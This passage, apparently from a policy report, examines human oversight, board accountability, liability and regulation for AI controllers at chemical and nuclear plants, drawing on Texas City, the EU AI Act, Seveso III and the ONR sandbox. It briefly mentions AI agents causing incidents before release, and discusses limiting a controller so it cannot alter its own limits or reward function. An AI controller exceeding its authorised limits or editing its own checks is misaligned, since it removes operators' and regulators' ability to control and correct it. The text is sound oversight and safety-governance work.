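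- **A safety threshold:** the solvent plant's controller needs approval before going above 151 °C.
- **Another sensor:** a second thermometer disagrees with the first by more than 2 °C.
- **A change of state:** the unit moves from normal running to start-up, or to a new grade of feed.

This is more practical than asking a person to approve every action, because operators would soon click through the requests.

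Giving the AI its own identity in the logs, as the guidance recommends, also protects staff. Without it, an investigator who sees that the coolant valve closed at 02:14 may blame the night operator for something the AI did. The thresholds for returning to control without AI should cover poor performance as well as safety. The agencies leave the numbers to each company, and set no minimum response time and no limit on how much control an AI may have.

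Honeywell, which sells AI systems for industrial plants, argues for giving them more responsibility. Ford proposes that AI begin with warnings and advice, then take on more responsibility within defined boundaries as evidence accumulates. He presents the Port Arthur pilot as an early step in this process and the Borouge pilot as a late one. He also wants explicit rules about what the AI may recommend, what it may execute, and when people or existing automation take precedence.

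Both positions require clear boundaries and testing before wider use, but they differ over whether human involvement is a lasting safeguard or something a company can reduce after enough good results. A strong practical argument for Ford's approach is that operators can watch the AI's advice for months before letting it control a valve. However, a clean record at the advisory stage is only partial evidence that the AI is ready for direct control, because operators may have prevented problems by rejecting bad recommendations.

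Stepwise expansion has another drawback that Ford doesn't address. Each increase in the AI's authority gives operators less practice, so they can become less able to take over from it even as the evidence supporting it grows. He also describes how to increase authority but gives no test for reducing it. An operating company could combine the two approaches by pairing every increase with a manual drill and a rule for withdrawing the added authority. For example, the controller might lose its wider temperature range if a crew fails its drill.

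Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act would make some of this compulsory for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, once its duties for them apply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must build in oversight measures where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the operating company to take, or do both. In proportion to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

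- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last two points cover refusal, reversal and pausing. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and it specifies no response time. The words "safe state" matter for a plant because an AI controller can halt correctly while the reactor it was controlling continues to heat up. To demonstrate compliance at the solvent plant, a supplier would reasonably have to test the stop button together with the fallback.

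### Protecting staff who stop production

An operator who shuts down the plant causes a loss that everyone can see, while the accident that might have followed remains hypothetical. Suppose a shutdown costs €200,000, and an explosion would cost €50 million. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the explosion, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of an explosion exceeds

200,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.004

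or one in 250. An operator who shuts down at exactly that level of risk makes the right decision every time, yet in 249 cases out of 250 there would have been no explosion. A manager who criticises "unnecessary" shutdowns will therefore mostly be criticising good decisions. The real threshold is somewhat higher because shutdowns carry risks of their own, and it would be lower if the calculation put a value on the lives at stake.

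The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety offers some protection to workers who intervene. Employers must ensure that workers can take appropriate steps in serious and imminent danger when they can't reach their supervisor, and may not put them at a disadvantage for doing so unless the workers were careless or negligent. This protection doesn't cover a common situation with AI, in which the controller behaves strangely but nobody can yet say that it is dangerous.

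Company rules can protect anyone who pauses the AI or stops the plant in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. Reviewers should consider what the operator could see at the time. Bonuses for a shift's output discourage intervention, because each intervention costs the whole crew money. Pausing should also cost the plant as little as possible. If a pause costs a few hundred euros in extra steam rather than a day's production, people will pause early, while there is still time to correct a mistake.

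### What override rates can and cannot measure

The rate at which operators override the AI is hard to interpret as a measure of oversight. A rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent, that the crew has stopped checking, or that people are afraid to intervene. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi had no manual takeovers, but the operators' phone calls suggest that some of them considered taking over. When the rate is high, the crew may be catching real errors or rejecting unfamiliar but good decisions.

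According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), researchers have no agreed figure for how often people should accept an AI's advice, and usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. Suppose two crews each receive 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One crew rejects exactly those 10, while the other rejects 10 good ones and accepts all the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first crew made no mistakes and the second did worse than if it had accepted every recommendation.

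A company needs to measure both the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject and the share of correct ones that they accept. On the live plant, wrong recommendations may be too rare to give a reliable rate, and deliberately introducing them would be dangerous. Bainbridge also warned that artificially increasing the computer's failures would destroy operators' trust in it. A company can instead test operators safely in a simulator and tell them in advance that some recommendations will be wrong.

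Tests with planted errors need many cases. If an operator catches eight of ten, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Pooling results across a crew narrows the range but can hide one person who accepts everything. Live override records are more useful for spotting changes over time, especially if operators note their reasons. If the controller's prediction errors have doubled while the override rate has fallen, someone should find out whether the crew is still checking.

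## What boards decide and who answers for harm

A company's board of directors or the managers it appoints decide on staffing, bonuses and how much an AI controller may change. A control-room operator's options when the controller misbehaves depend on these earlier decisions. After an accident, courts and investigators have to establish how much of the harm was due to the board and how much to suppliers, managers and the crew.

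### What a board can decide

A board can set rules before any proposal arrives, but it can't usefully judge whether 158 °C is a safe temperature for the solvent plant's reactor. Directors may meet eight times a year for a few hours, and many come from finance or law. They would have to rely on a summary, probably from the managers who want the extra output.

The first rule sets out what the AI systems have authority to do. The solvent plant's board might let them move setpoints within ranges that the review panel has approved, but forbid them to change their own limits, software or reward function. The board can also name risks that it won't accept for any profit, such as accidents that could kill a neighbour more often than once in a million years. It can keep the decision on some proposals for itself, including any that could create a new kind of accident or that engineers could not reverse.

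The board should also confirm that any control-room operator may stop production, and decide who may restart it. Restarts deserve a separate rule because they are dangerous and a stopped plant loses money every hour. Whoever authorises a restart should not have a bonus that depends on output.

Under these rules, the directors could reject the original solvent proposal without understanding relief valves, because the panel estimated one accident in 10,000 years. But they would have to trust that figure, which came from people who work for the plant. So they need independent assurance from an engineer who reports directly to the board, chooses which approved changes to examine, and traces each one from the proposal to the installed pipe. Even the panel's independent members can't do this job, because they would be checking their own decisions.

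### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation column. At 1:04 p.m. the column held 158 feet (48 m) of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet (2.4 m), according to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The liquid forced open three relief valves and flowed to a drum with a stack, which released it into the open air. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In the news release accompanying the report, the CSB (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

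At the agency's urging, BP also set up and funded an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, published its report that January. According to the panel's statement, as reported by CBS News, BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and mistook this for evidence that its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) was also acceptable. The panel found "material deficiencies" across BP's five US refineries. This criticism is more credible because BP paid for the review.

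Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and sprains, which happen often enough to measure. Explosions are too rare for that. If the risk of an explosion rose from one in 1,000 a year to one in 50, the chance of five years without one would still be

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

so nine boards in ten would see nothing wrong, and a campaign about gloves and handrails could improve the injury rate throughout. An AI controller adds a similar risk, because output and energy use can improve while the plant moves closer to its limits.

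There were warnings at the Texas City refinery. The CSB report describes a further decline in process safety in 2004, budget cuts in 2005, and a key risk for that year worded as "Texas City kills someone". The agency later asked BP to appoint a director with process-safety expertise and to adopt new safety indicators. According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the Baker Panel wanted an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years and BP to publish its progress.

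These recommendations were sensible, but those from the panel covered only refineries. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people. A board that commissions assurance for one part of the business learns little about the others, so a company with AI controllers at several sites should inspect more than the site that had the last accident.

### What inspectors found about directors

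British inspectors found similar weaknesses in 2021, when HSE examined how senior leaders managed major hazards. HSE inspector Amanda Cockton summarises the results in an article with Walker and Nicholas in *Competent Authority's Messages to Industry*. Some senior leaders had no formal training in major hazards and didn't appreciate the risks at their own sites. Bad news from front-line and technical staff did not reach them. Some boards had no member accountable for process safety and relied too heavily on safety managers. Companies also used poor indicators and left audit actions overdue or without an owner.

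HSE chose sites with warning signs, such as poor performance, many incidents or a recent takeover, so the results don't show how common these failings are across the industry. Cockton gives no figures for any of them. She recommends that every board have at least one member accountable for process safety, and that directors take a leadership course. The article appears on the website of a skills organisation, and Cockton sits on the board of a related training programme, so she has some interest in recommending courses. The advice is still reasonable, because directors who can't explain what a safety instrumented system does will struggle to notice when a report about one is missing.

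### Five indicators for the board

A board needs a few figures that tend to change before an accident. Each of these five can mislead:

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on safety systems: how often automatic shutdowns or relief valves act | The AI controller runs too close to the limits | Events are rare, so a rise from two to four a year may be chance |
| Bypassed protections: hours during which staff have switched off a trip or an alarm | Crews are working around faulty equipment | It misses unrecorded bypasses and treats vital and minor protections alike |
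| Cumulative AI changes: movement since the last full review, as a share of the permitted total | Small steps are adding up | It can miss several variables approaching their limits together |
| Overrides: AI actions that operators stopped or reversed | The controller is getting worse | A low figure may mean that the crew has stopped checking |
| Overdue reviews: hazard studies, tests and audit actions past their due date | The plant has too few reviewers | Staff can close a review on time without doing it properly |

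Directors should read the number of demands on the safety systems together with the bypass hours. Fewer demands would normally be good news, but not if bypass hours have risen, because a trip that staff have switched off never acts.

Linking bonuses to the indicators would make them less reliable. A manager with a target for overdue reviews can meet it by shortening the reviews, and the CSB's analysis of BP's safety culture includes a subsection titled "Check the box". The assurance engineer can counter such shortcuts by repeating a few closed reviews each quarter. It would also help if someone from the control room described one recent upset to the board in person, so that directors could ask questions and hear an account that managers hadn't softened.

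### Responsibility along the chain

Suppose the solvent plant installs an update to its AI controller that misreads the off-gas analyser. The reactor overheats at night, and gas escapes. Several parties could have prevented this:

| Party | What it controls | How it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The learning software inside the controller | Knew that unusual inputs cause erratic outputs, but told nobody |
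| Vendor | The finished controller and its updates | Released an update that expects different units |
| Integrator | The connections to the plant | Did not test the analyser signal after the update |
| Operating company | Staffing, limits and maintenance | Gave the panel too little time to review the update |
| Approving manager | The decision to install | Signed before the shadow period had ended |
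| Control-room operator | The response that night | Saw the temperature rise but waited for permission to act |

CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to define these roles in advance with the AI manufacturer, the control-system supplier and any integrator, much as customers and providers divide responsibility for cloud computing. They also want contracts to require explicit details of a product's AI features and information about where the models come from and where they run. The Irish law firm Matheson gives more specific advice in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). For each safety-critical digital element, a company should establish who can change it, who reviews its performance, and who decides when to correct it. The firm wrote this for makers of medicines and medical devices, but it applies equally well to an AI controller.

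Contracts also determine who pays. Software suppliers often cap their liability to customers, sometimes at about a year's fees. If the solvent plant pays €200,000 a year for its controller and an explosion costs €50 million, a cap of one year's fees would leave the company with more than 99% of the loss, even if the supplier caused all of it. A company that can't negotiate a higher cap should at least know this before its board approves the purchase.

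### How blame falls on the operator

The operator's action, or failure to act, is usually the last entry in the log before an accident. The decisions that made it dangerous may be months old and spread across several companies. Investigators also know the outcome, so an alarm that was one of 20 at the time looks like an obvious warning.

The CSB's Texas City inquiry looked beyond the workers who overfilled the column. The control-room operator's screen showed product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. The CSB also listed instruments that malfunctioned that day, and examined staffing, fatigue and training. A more careful operator might still have noticed the problem, but replacing the operator would not have fixed the screen or the instruments.

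CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. This applies as much to the people who designed the controller, set its limits and approved it as to the person nearest the stop button. If the solvent plant ran at 158 °C and its crew had too little time to rescue the reactor, whoever approved that temperature while counting the operator as a safeguard would be responsible.

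Named owners make such decisions visible. Each limit, model version and bypass should have one person who answers for it, and that person needs the power to refuse a change and the budget to fix a fault. Without that power and budget, naming an owner only shifts blame to someone more senior. When managers refuse an owner's request for money or staff, the record should include both the request and the refusal. Operators remain responsible for misconduct such as deliberately silencing a critical alarm.

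### What a decision record must contain

An investigator who has never seen the plant should be able to work out what changed, why people allowed it and what the equipment then did. For an AI change, the record needs:

- the original proposal, with the data, assumptions and alternatives behind it
- an exact copy of the model, its reward function and its limits, including filter settings
- the test results, including failed tests
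- the name of each person who approved or objected, what they saw, and the conditions they set
- evidence that the installed version and equipment match what they approved
- every input the AI received and every command it issued, before and after any filter changed it
- the state of the plant at the time, including alarms, bypasses and temporary equipment
- each action by an operator, under a separate identity from the AI's

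Each entry also needs a timestamp, as CISA recommends, but timestamps help only if the clocks agree. If the AI closes a coolant valve at 02:14:00 and the operator takes over at 02:14:40, an AI clock that runs one minute fast will make the log show the valve closing at 02:15:00, after the operator took control.

Engineers can test the record by replaying a day's inputs through the saved model and checking that it produces the same commands. This may not work for a language model, because developers usually build some randomness into its answers, so the company must save the answers themselves. Even a perfect replay doesn't explain why the model chose those commands, and CISA considers it an open question whether current tools explain AI decisions well enough for industrial control.

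Twenty-five years is a reasonable period for keeping instrument records, because European product liability law allows claims for slow-developing injuries for up to that long. Storage is cheap, since a plant that saves 500 eight-byte readings a second produces about 126 gigabytes a year, or a little over three terabytes over the whole period.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have had unusual influence on what directors must do. Under a 1996 decision called *Caremark*, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just a poor decision, and for years courts dismissed most such claims early.

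*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business, and let the case continue.

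In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, automated flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a matter of publicity and legal risk. The court allowed the claim against the directors to continue, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

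Both decisions came before trial, so neither court found that the directors had done what the shareholders alleged. Damages in such cases go to the company, not to victims. The lesson for a chemical company is that its board needs to discuss process safety regularly, including AI systems that affect it, and needs a reliable way to hear bad news. The duty is fairly easy to meet. A board that received all five indicators every quarter and drew the wrong conclusions would probably face little risk of liability under *Caremark*.

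### Who can claim under the EU's product liability law

European law gives injured people a more direct claim, against the maker of a defective product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a company installs it on site or uses it through the cloud. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and the two sets of rules will overlap for about ten years. Each EU country must write the new rules into national law. In late October 2026, Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

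Only natural persons can claim under the directive. If a defective AI controller causes an explosion at the solvent plant, a neighbour can seek compensation from the maker for an injury, a damaged house, and a van used for both work and family trips. An injured operator can also claim. A bakery company next door can't claim for its ovens, and the operating company can't claim for its reactor. Someone who loses income only because the police closed the road can't claim either. National law may still help some of those excluded.

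A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Outsiders can rarely prove this about a trained model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a requirement that it be able to keep logs. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

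The disclosure rule binds only the defendant, normally the vendor, but at an industrial plant the operating company may hold most of the logs. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that, under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, Italian courts can order third parties to disclose AI logs and oversight records. But the penalty for refusing is €1,500 to €10,000, which is small compared with a claim for an explosion.

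A vendor can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for some types of product. Unexpected behaviour from a learning system is not in itself a defence. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the published version of the same law, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The vendor cannot pay the neighbour less because the operating company also made mistakes, but it may be able to recover part of the money from that company afterwards. A contract between the vendor and the operating company cannot limit the neighbour's claim.

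### How later changes shift liability

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence does not cover defects in software that the maker still controls, including its updates. Control includes the ability to send updates and extends to changes that the maker has authorised others to make. If the vendor of the solvent plant's controller retrains it, or agrees to let the plant's engineers do so, the vendor remains liable for any resulting defects.

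An operating company that makes a "substantial modification" outside the maker's control and then puts the product into service counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it

1. changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and
2. creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

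If the plant's engineers connected the new off-gas analyser without the vendor's agreement, the company might be liable for the controller as if it had manufactured it. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. A company that builds a controller for its own use is also a manufacturer.

This gives vendors a legal reason to describe planned retraining in their first risk assessment, as makers of medical devices do in a predetermined change plan. Retraining within such a plan would probably not count as a substantial modification. Liability is less clear when the company running the plant retrains the model without the vendor's agreement but the vendor can still send updates. The definition could mean that the vendor keeps control and stays liable, or that the company has taken over as manufacturer. Courts will have to settle this,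 so a contract should state who may retrain the model and require written consent each time.

A controller that learns continuously can also undergo a substantial modification. It then counts as newly supplied from the moment of the change, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. A controller sold before December 2026 could probably come under the new rules this way. Freezing the model between updates makes it much easier to prove which version was running and who was responsible for it.

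Britain may also start treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. Its Law Commission opened a consultation on the change on 8 October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Strict liability, insurance or personal duties

Politicians disagree about whether Europe needs more AI liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already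 provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development, which has been debated more since AI agents caused incidents before commercial release. This would fill a gap, because a maker isn't liable under the product directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The gap is probably smaller for AI controllers, since a trial on a working commercial plant may well count as putting the controller into service.

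The economic case for strict liability is that a company takes more care when it must pay for all the harm it causes. Imagine that an explosion at the solvent plant would cost other people €500 million, and that a larger relief valve would reduce its frequency from one in 10,000 a year to one in 100,000. The valve would then prevent an average of

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × €500 million = €45,000

of harm a year. If it costs €20,000 a year, a company that is liable for everything should buy it. But if the company has only €100 million and would go bankrupt, it can lose no more than that. The valve then saves it just €9,000 a year, and the company has no financial reason to buy it. Strict liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Companies might also avoid AI controllers that would have made their plants safer, if the law exposed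 them to more liability for an AI's mistakes than for an operator's.

Compulsory insurance for the full €500 million would restore the incentive if the insurer reduced the premium by about €45,000 for a plant with the larger valve. Insurers can inspect many plants and learn from all of them. But they have few past claims to use in pricing AI controllers, and if they charge every plant the same premium, the company saves €20,000 by leaving the valve out. Italy's decree lets injured people ask whether the company has liability insurance and claim directly from the insurer. This speeds up payment, but the insurer pays only up to the policy limit.

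Personal duties also address managers' short-term incentives. A manager who expects to move on after three years faces only a 0.03% chance that a one-in-10,000-year accident will happen before then, but receives a bonus for higher output every year. Italy has made it a crime for a professional user of high-risk AI to intentionally omit legally required human oversight if this endangers lives. A prison sentence is hard to pass on to shareholders, but civil damages are easier to pass on, as the insurers' payment in the Boeing case showed.

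Company liability backed by compulsory insurance seems the best way to ensure that victims receive compensation, because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Personal duties are more useful for things individuals control, such as keeping honest records, maintaining a reporting system and leaving protections switched on. If managers also faced personal penalties for honest misjudgements, they would have another reason to keep bad news from the board, already one of the failings HSE's inspectors found.

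## What regulators require and approve

Safety regulators can step in earlier than courts, which usually deal with an AI controller only after someone has been hurt. How much earlier depends on the country and the industry. A nuclear regulator may have to approve any important change before a plant makes it, whereas a workplace inspector may not hear of a change until months afterward. Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI controllers existed.

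### Three ways to regulate a modification

A regulator can require approval before a change, require a safety case that the company keeps valid, or impose general duties and enforce them by inspection. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe for a stated use. The table shows how each method applies to the solvent plant's proposal to run its reactor at 158 °C and return off-gas to the feed.

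| Method | What the company does | What the regulator does | Who might notice the undersized relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Applies, and waits for an answer before starting work | Examines the proposal and can refuse it | The regulator's engineers, if the company's panel missed it |
| Safety case | Rewrites its argument to cover operation above 155 °C | Reads the revision and can challenge it | The company's engineers, when they redo the relief calculation |
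| General duties | Assesses the risk, adds safeguards and goes ahead | Inspects later and can order the plant to stop | The company's panel, or an inspector months afterwards |

Only prior approval guarantees that someone outside the company looks at a proposed change before anyone is exposed to it. But it is slow, and company staff may check less carefully if they expect the regulator to find their mistakes. It also works poorly for a controller that engineers retrain twice a year, unless the regulator approves a retraining plan.

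A safety case makes the company consider the whole plant. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which describes trials with the nuclear industry, mock safety cases for AI rest on three claims: people have defined the system's requirements well enough, the system meets them at first, and it will continue to meet them. At the solvent plant, the company would have to acknowledge in a revised case that operators no longer have time to bring the reactor back under control. But the company writes the case itself, usually after its managers have decided they want the change.

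General duties cost the least to administer. But if inspectors visit once a year, an unsafe modification made at a random time runs for six months on average before an outsider has any chance to see it. With a visit every three years, the average is eighteen months. The inspector must also know what to look for, because retraining a controller changes nothing visible on the site.

Most countries combine these methods. A British nuclear site needs a licence and a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can add hold points for particular modifications. A large European chemical plant must produce a safety report, undergo regular inspections and meet general duties towards its workers.

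### Britain's goal-setting law

The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so HSE considers that it applies whatever technology a company uses, including AI. A company must assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety at work, including cyber threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of controlling it. The solvent plant's larger relief valve costs €20,000 a year and prevents an average of €45,000 of harm, so the company would have to fit it.

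HSE wants companies to manage AI risk like any other risk. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. It also intends to consult on digital reporting and on possible amendments to the regulations on reporting accidents and dangerous occurrences. Adding a question to the reporting form about whether AI was controlling the equipment would be an easy way to start collecting national figures on such incidents.

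HSE has also examined how AI interacts with process safety at major-hazard sites, probably in a project called SAFEHAZ, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists SAFEHAZ as one of 20 projects that received seed grants of up to £200,000, with leads from HSE's research centre and the consultancy Emlyn Square. HSE does not appear to have published the results. Until it does, or issues the new guidance, plant managers have little more than the general duty as a guide to what HSE expects of an AI controller.

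That duty depends on a risk assessment. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Chambers, an HSE scientist, argues that HAZOP and other familiar techniques need adapting because they miss risks specific to AI, and that companies may find it harder to demonstrate compliance. HSE funded the work, but the opinions are his own and not HSE policy.

### What the nuclear sandbox tested

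In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a new technology together before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency first ran one for AI in 2023. The second round ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with HSE, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and four nuclear companies. It covered the use of AI in weld inspection, proposed by Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builders of Hinkley Point C, and in waste handling, proposed by Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services.

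| Task | What the AI would do | Performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sort X-ray images into clear and defective, then judge which defects need action | Target: 90% probability of detecting such defects, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the images with defects that need action and samples the rest |
| Sludge handling | Estimate from video how runny the waste is, and advise how far to fill a container | Target: right for at least two of every three drops of sludge | Qualified staff decide |
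| Waste sorting | Pick out particular items by sight | About 80% detection so far | A gamma detector checks the items that the AI picks out |

The target for welds is the current industry standard, and it shows how much evidence even a simple task needs. If the AI found only 90% of defects, the chance that it would find 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

so 29 defective welds without a miss are just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. After one miss, the test needs 46 welds. Yet ONR points out that defects are scarce because the manufacturing is so good, and that developers may need data from other applications or artificial examples. Dangerous upsets at a chemical plant are scarce for the same reason.

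The sorting task must meet a much higher standard. The present manual process has sent no item to the wrong waste category, while an AI that detects 80% of items misses one in five. The gamma detector checks only the items the AI has picked out, so the missed items would presumably need another safeguard. Nobody has proposed running the task this way. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates savings of more than £400 million from autonomous sorting, which explains the interest in improving it.

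ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether any of them meets the safety requirements depends on its detailed design. Several of the other findings apply to chemical plants as well:

- A company that buys AI from a contractor stays legally accountable for it and needs enough expertise to question the supplier. Such expertise is in short supply in the nuclear industry.
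- Suppliers may resist handing over evidence about their models and training data because of intellectual property.
- A company should decide in advance which changes to the system or its data require full revalidation.
- An AI system moved to a different use needs a new assessment, even if the task looks similar.
- Operators can start with strict controls and relax them as they learn how often the AI is wrong.

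However, the sandbox provides little evidence about AI that controls a plant, because it dealt with computer vision and data classification, using models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Like the stroke software that the FDA regulates, these models do not alter what they examine, whereas a controller would. ONR considers this narrow kind of machine learning easier to validate than reinforcement learning or systems that keep learning. The central discussions for each case were held in online workshops and one-day meetings, and ONR states that the result is not a formal regulatory position.

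ONR also concluded that the project confirmed that Britain's goal-setting framework is suitable. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few applications in which other steps often limited the harm, particularly as the project's first aim was to accelerate deployment. Separate research that ONR commissioned found that nobody has yet identified suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have serious consequences, although AI combined with other technologies could work in a wide range of nuclear applications. The same research programme proposes monitors that limit what the AI can do, much like the runtime assurance that a chemical plant could use.

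### Seveso III and modified installations

The European Union's main law on major chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive of 2012. It covers sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances, and divides them into a lower and an upper tier. All of these sites need a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also write a safety report and review it at least every five years, or earlier if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. A serious failure of an AI controller at one plant could therefore oblige other upper-tier sites to review their reports.

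Article 11 requires a company to review its notification, accident policy, safety management system and safety report if a change to an installation, a process or the dangerous substances on site could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. The company must update them where necessary and tell the authority the details before making the change. The same applies if a change would move the site from one tier to the other.

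The solvent plant's proposal clearly qualifies because it would make a serious accident about a hundred times as likely. The company would have to inform the authority in advance. The article does not require it to wait for consent, although national law or a permit may. Authorities must prohibit operation where the safety measures are seriously deficient, so advance notice is useful only if someone at the authority reads it in time to act.

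It is less clear whether Article 11 applies to a new version of the AI controller. The company first judges whether the change "could have significant consequences". Most retraining would not meet that test, but allowing the controller to use a wider temperature range might. The test depends on the accident a change could cause, not on the technology, so it works equally well for changes proposed by an AI or an engineer.

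An AI optimiser could also change a plant's tier by raising the process temperature or pressure, even if the quantity of chemicals on site stays the same. For many flammable liquids, the lower tier starts at 5,000 tonnes. Where high temperature or pressure may create a major-accident hazard, the lower tier starts at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200. A company with 300 tonnes in process could be outside the directive under mild conditions and in its upper tier under harsher ones. A limit on the controller's temperature range can therefore have a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

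### Where a plant's AI falls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties, including the human oversight required by Article 14, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III does not list chemical manufacturing. An AI system also qualifies as high-risk through product law if it is a product in certain categories, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale.

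The solvent plant's AI controller is therefore probably not high-risk, unless it serves as a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment. The result depends on what each system does:

| AI system | Probable status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates part of a public gas network when pressure becomes dangerous | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Acts as a safety device on a pressure vessel that needs outside assessment | High-risk under product law | 2 August 2028 |
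| Stops a compressor to protect people nearby | Mainly under machinery law | AI-specific rules due by August 2028 |
| Adjusts the solvent reactor within fixed limits | Not high-risk | None |
| Proposes a new pipe route for engineers to review | Not high-risk | None |

How the Act applies to gas plants is less certain. Its 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An ordinary controller could meet the second half of that definition, because a bad command might cause an accident. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function, which would exclude the controller that runs the process. An operator of a gas-treatment unit that feeds the public network should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

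The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for safety components under product law (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The duties had been due to start in August 2026, before the technical standards were ready (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). One duty does apply to the solvent plant. Companies that use AI must take steps to ensure that their staff understand it, though the Omnibus made this duty less strict.

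### Machinery with AI in its safety functions

Disagreement over industrial AI nearly stopped the Omnibus from passing. Caroli reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, medical devices and other regulated products from the AI Act altogether, because existing law already covered them. In the final text, legislators moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The 2023 Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

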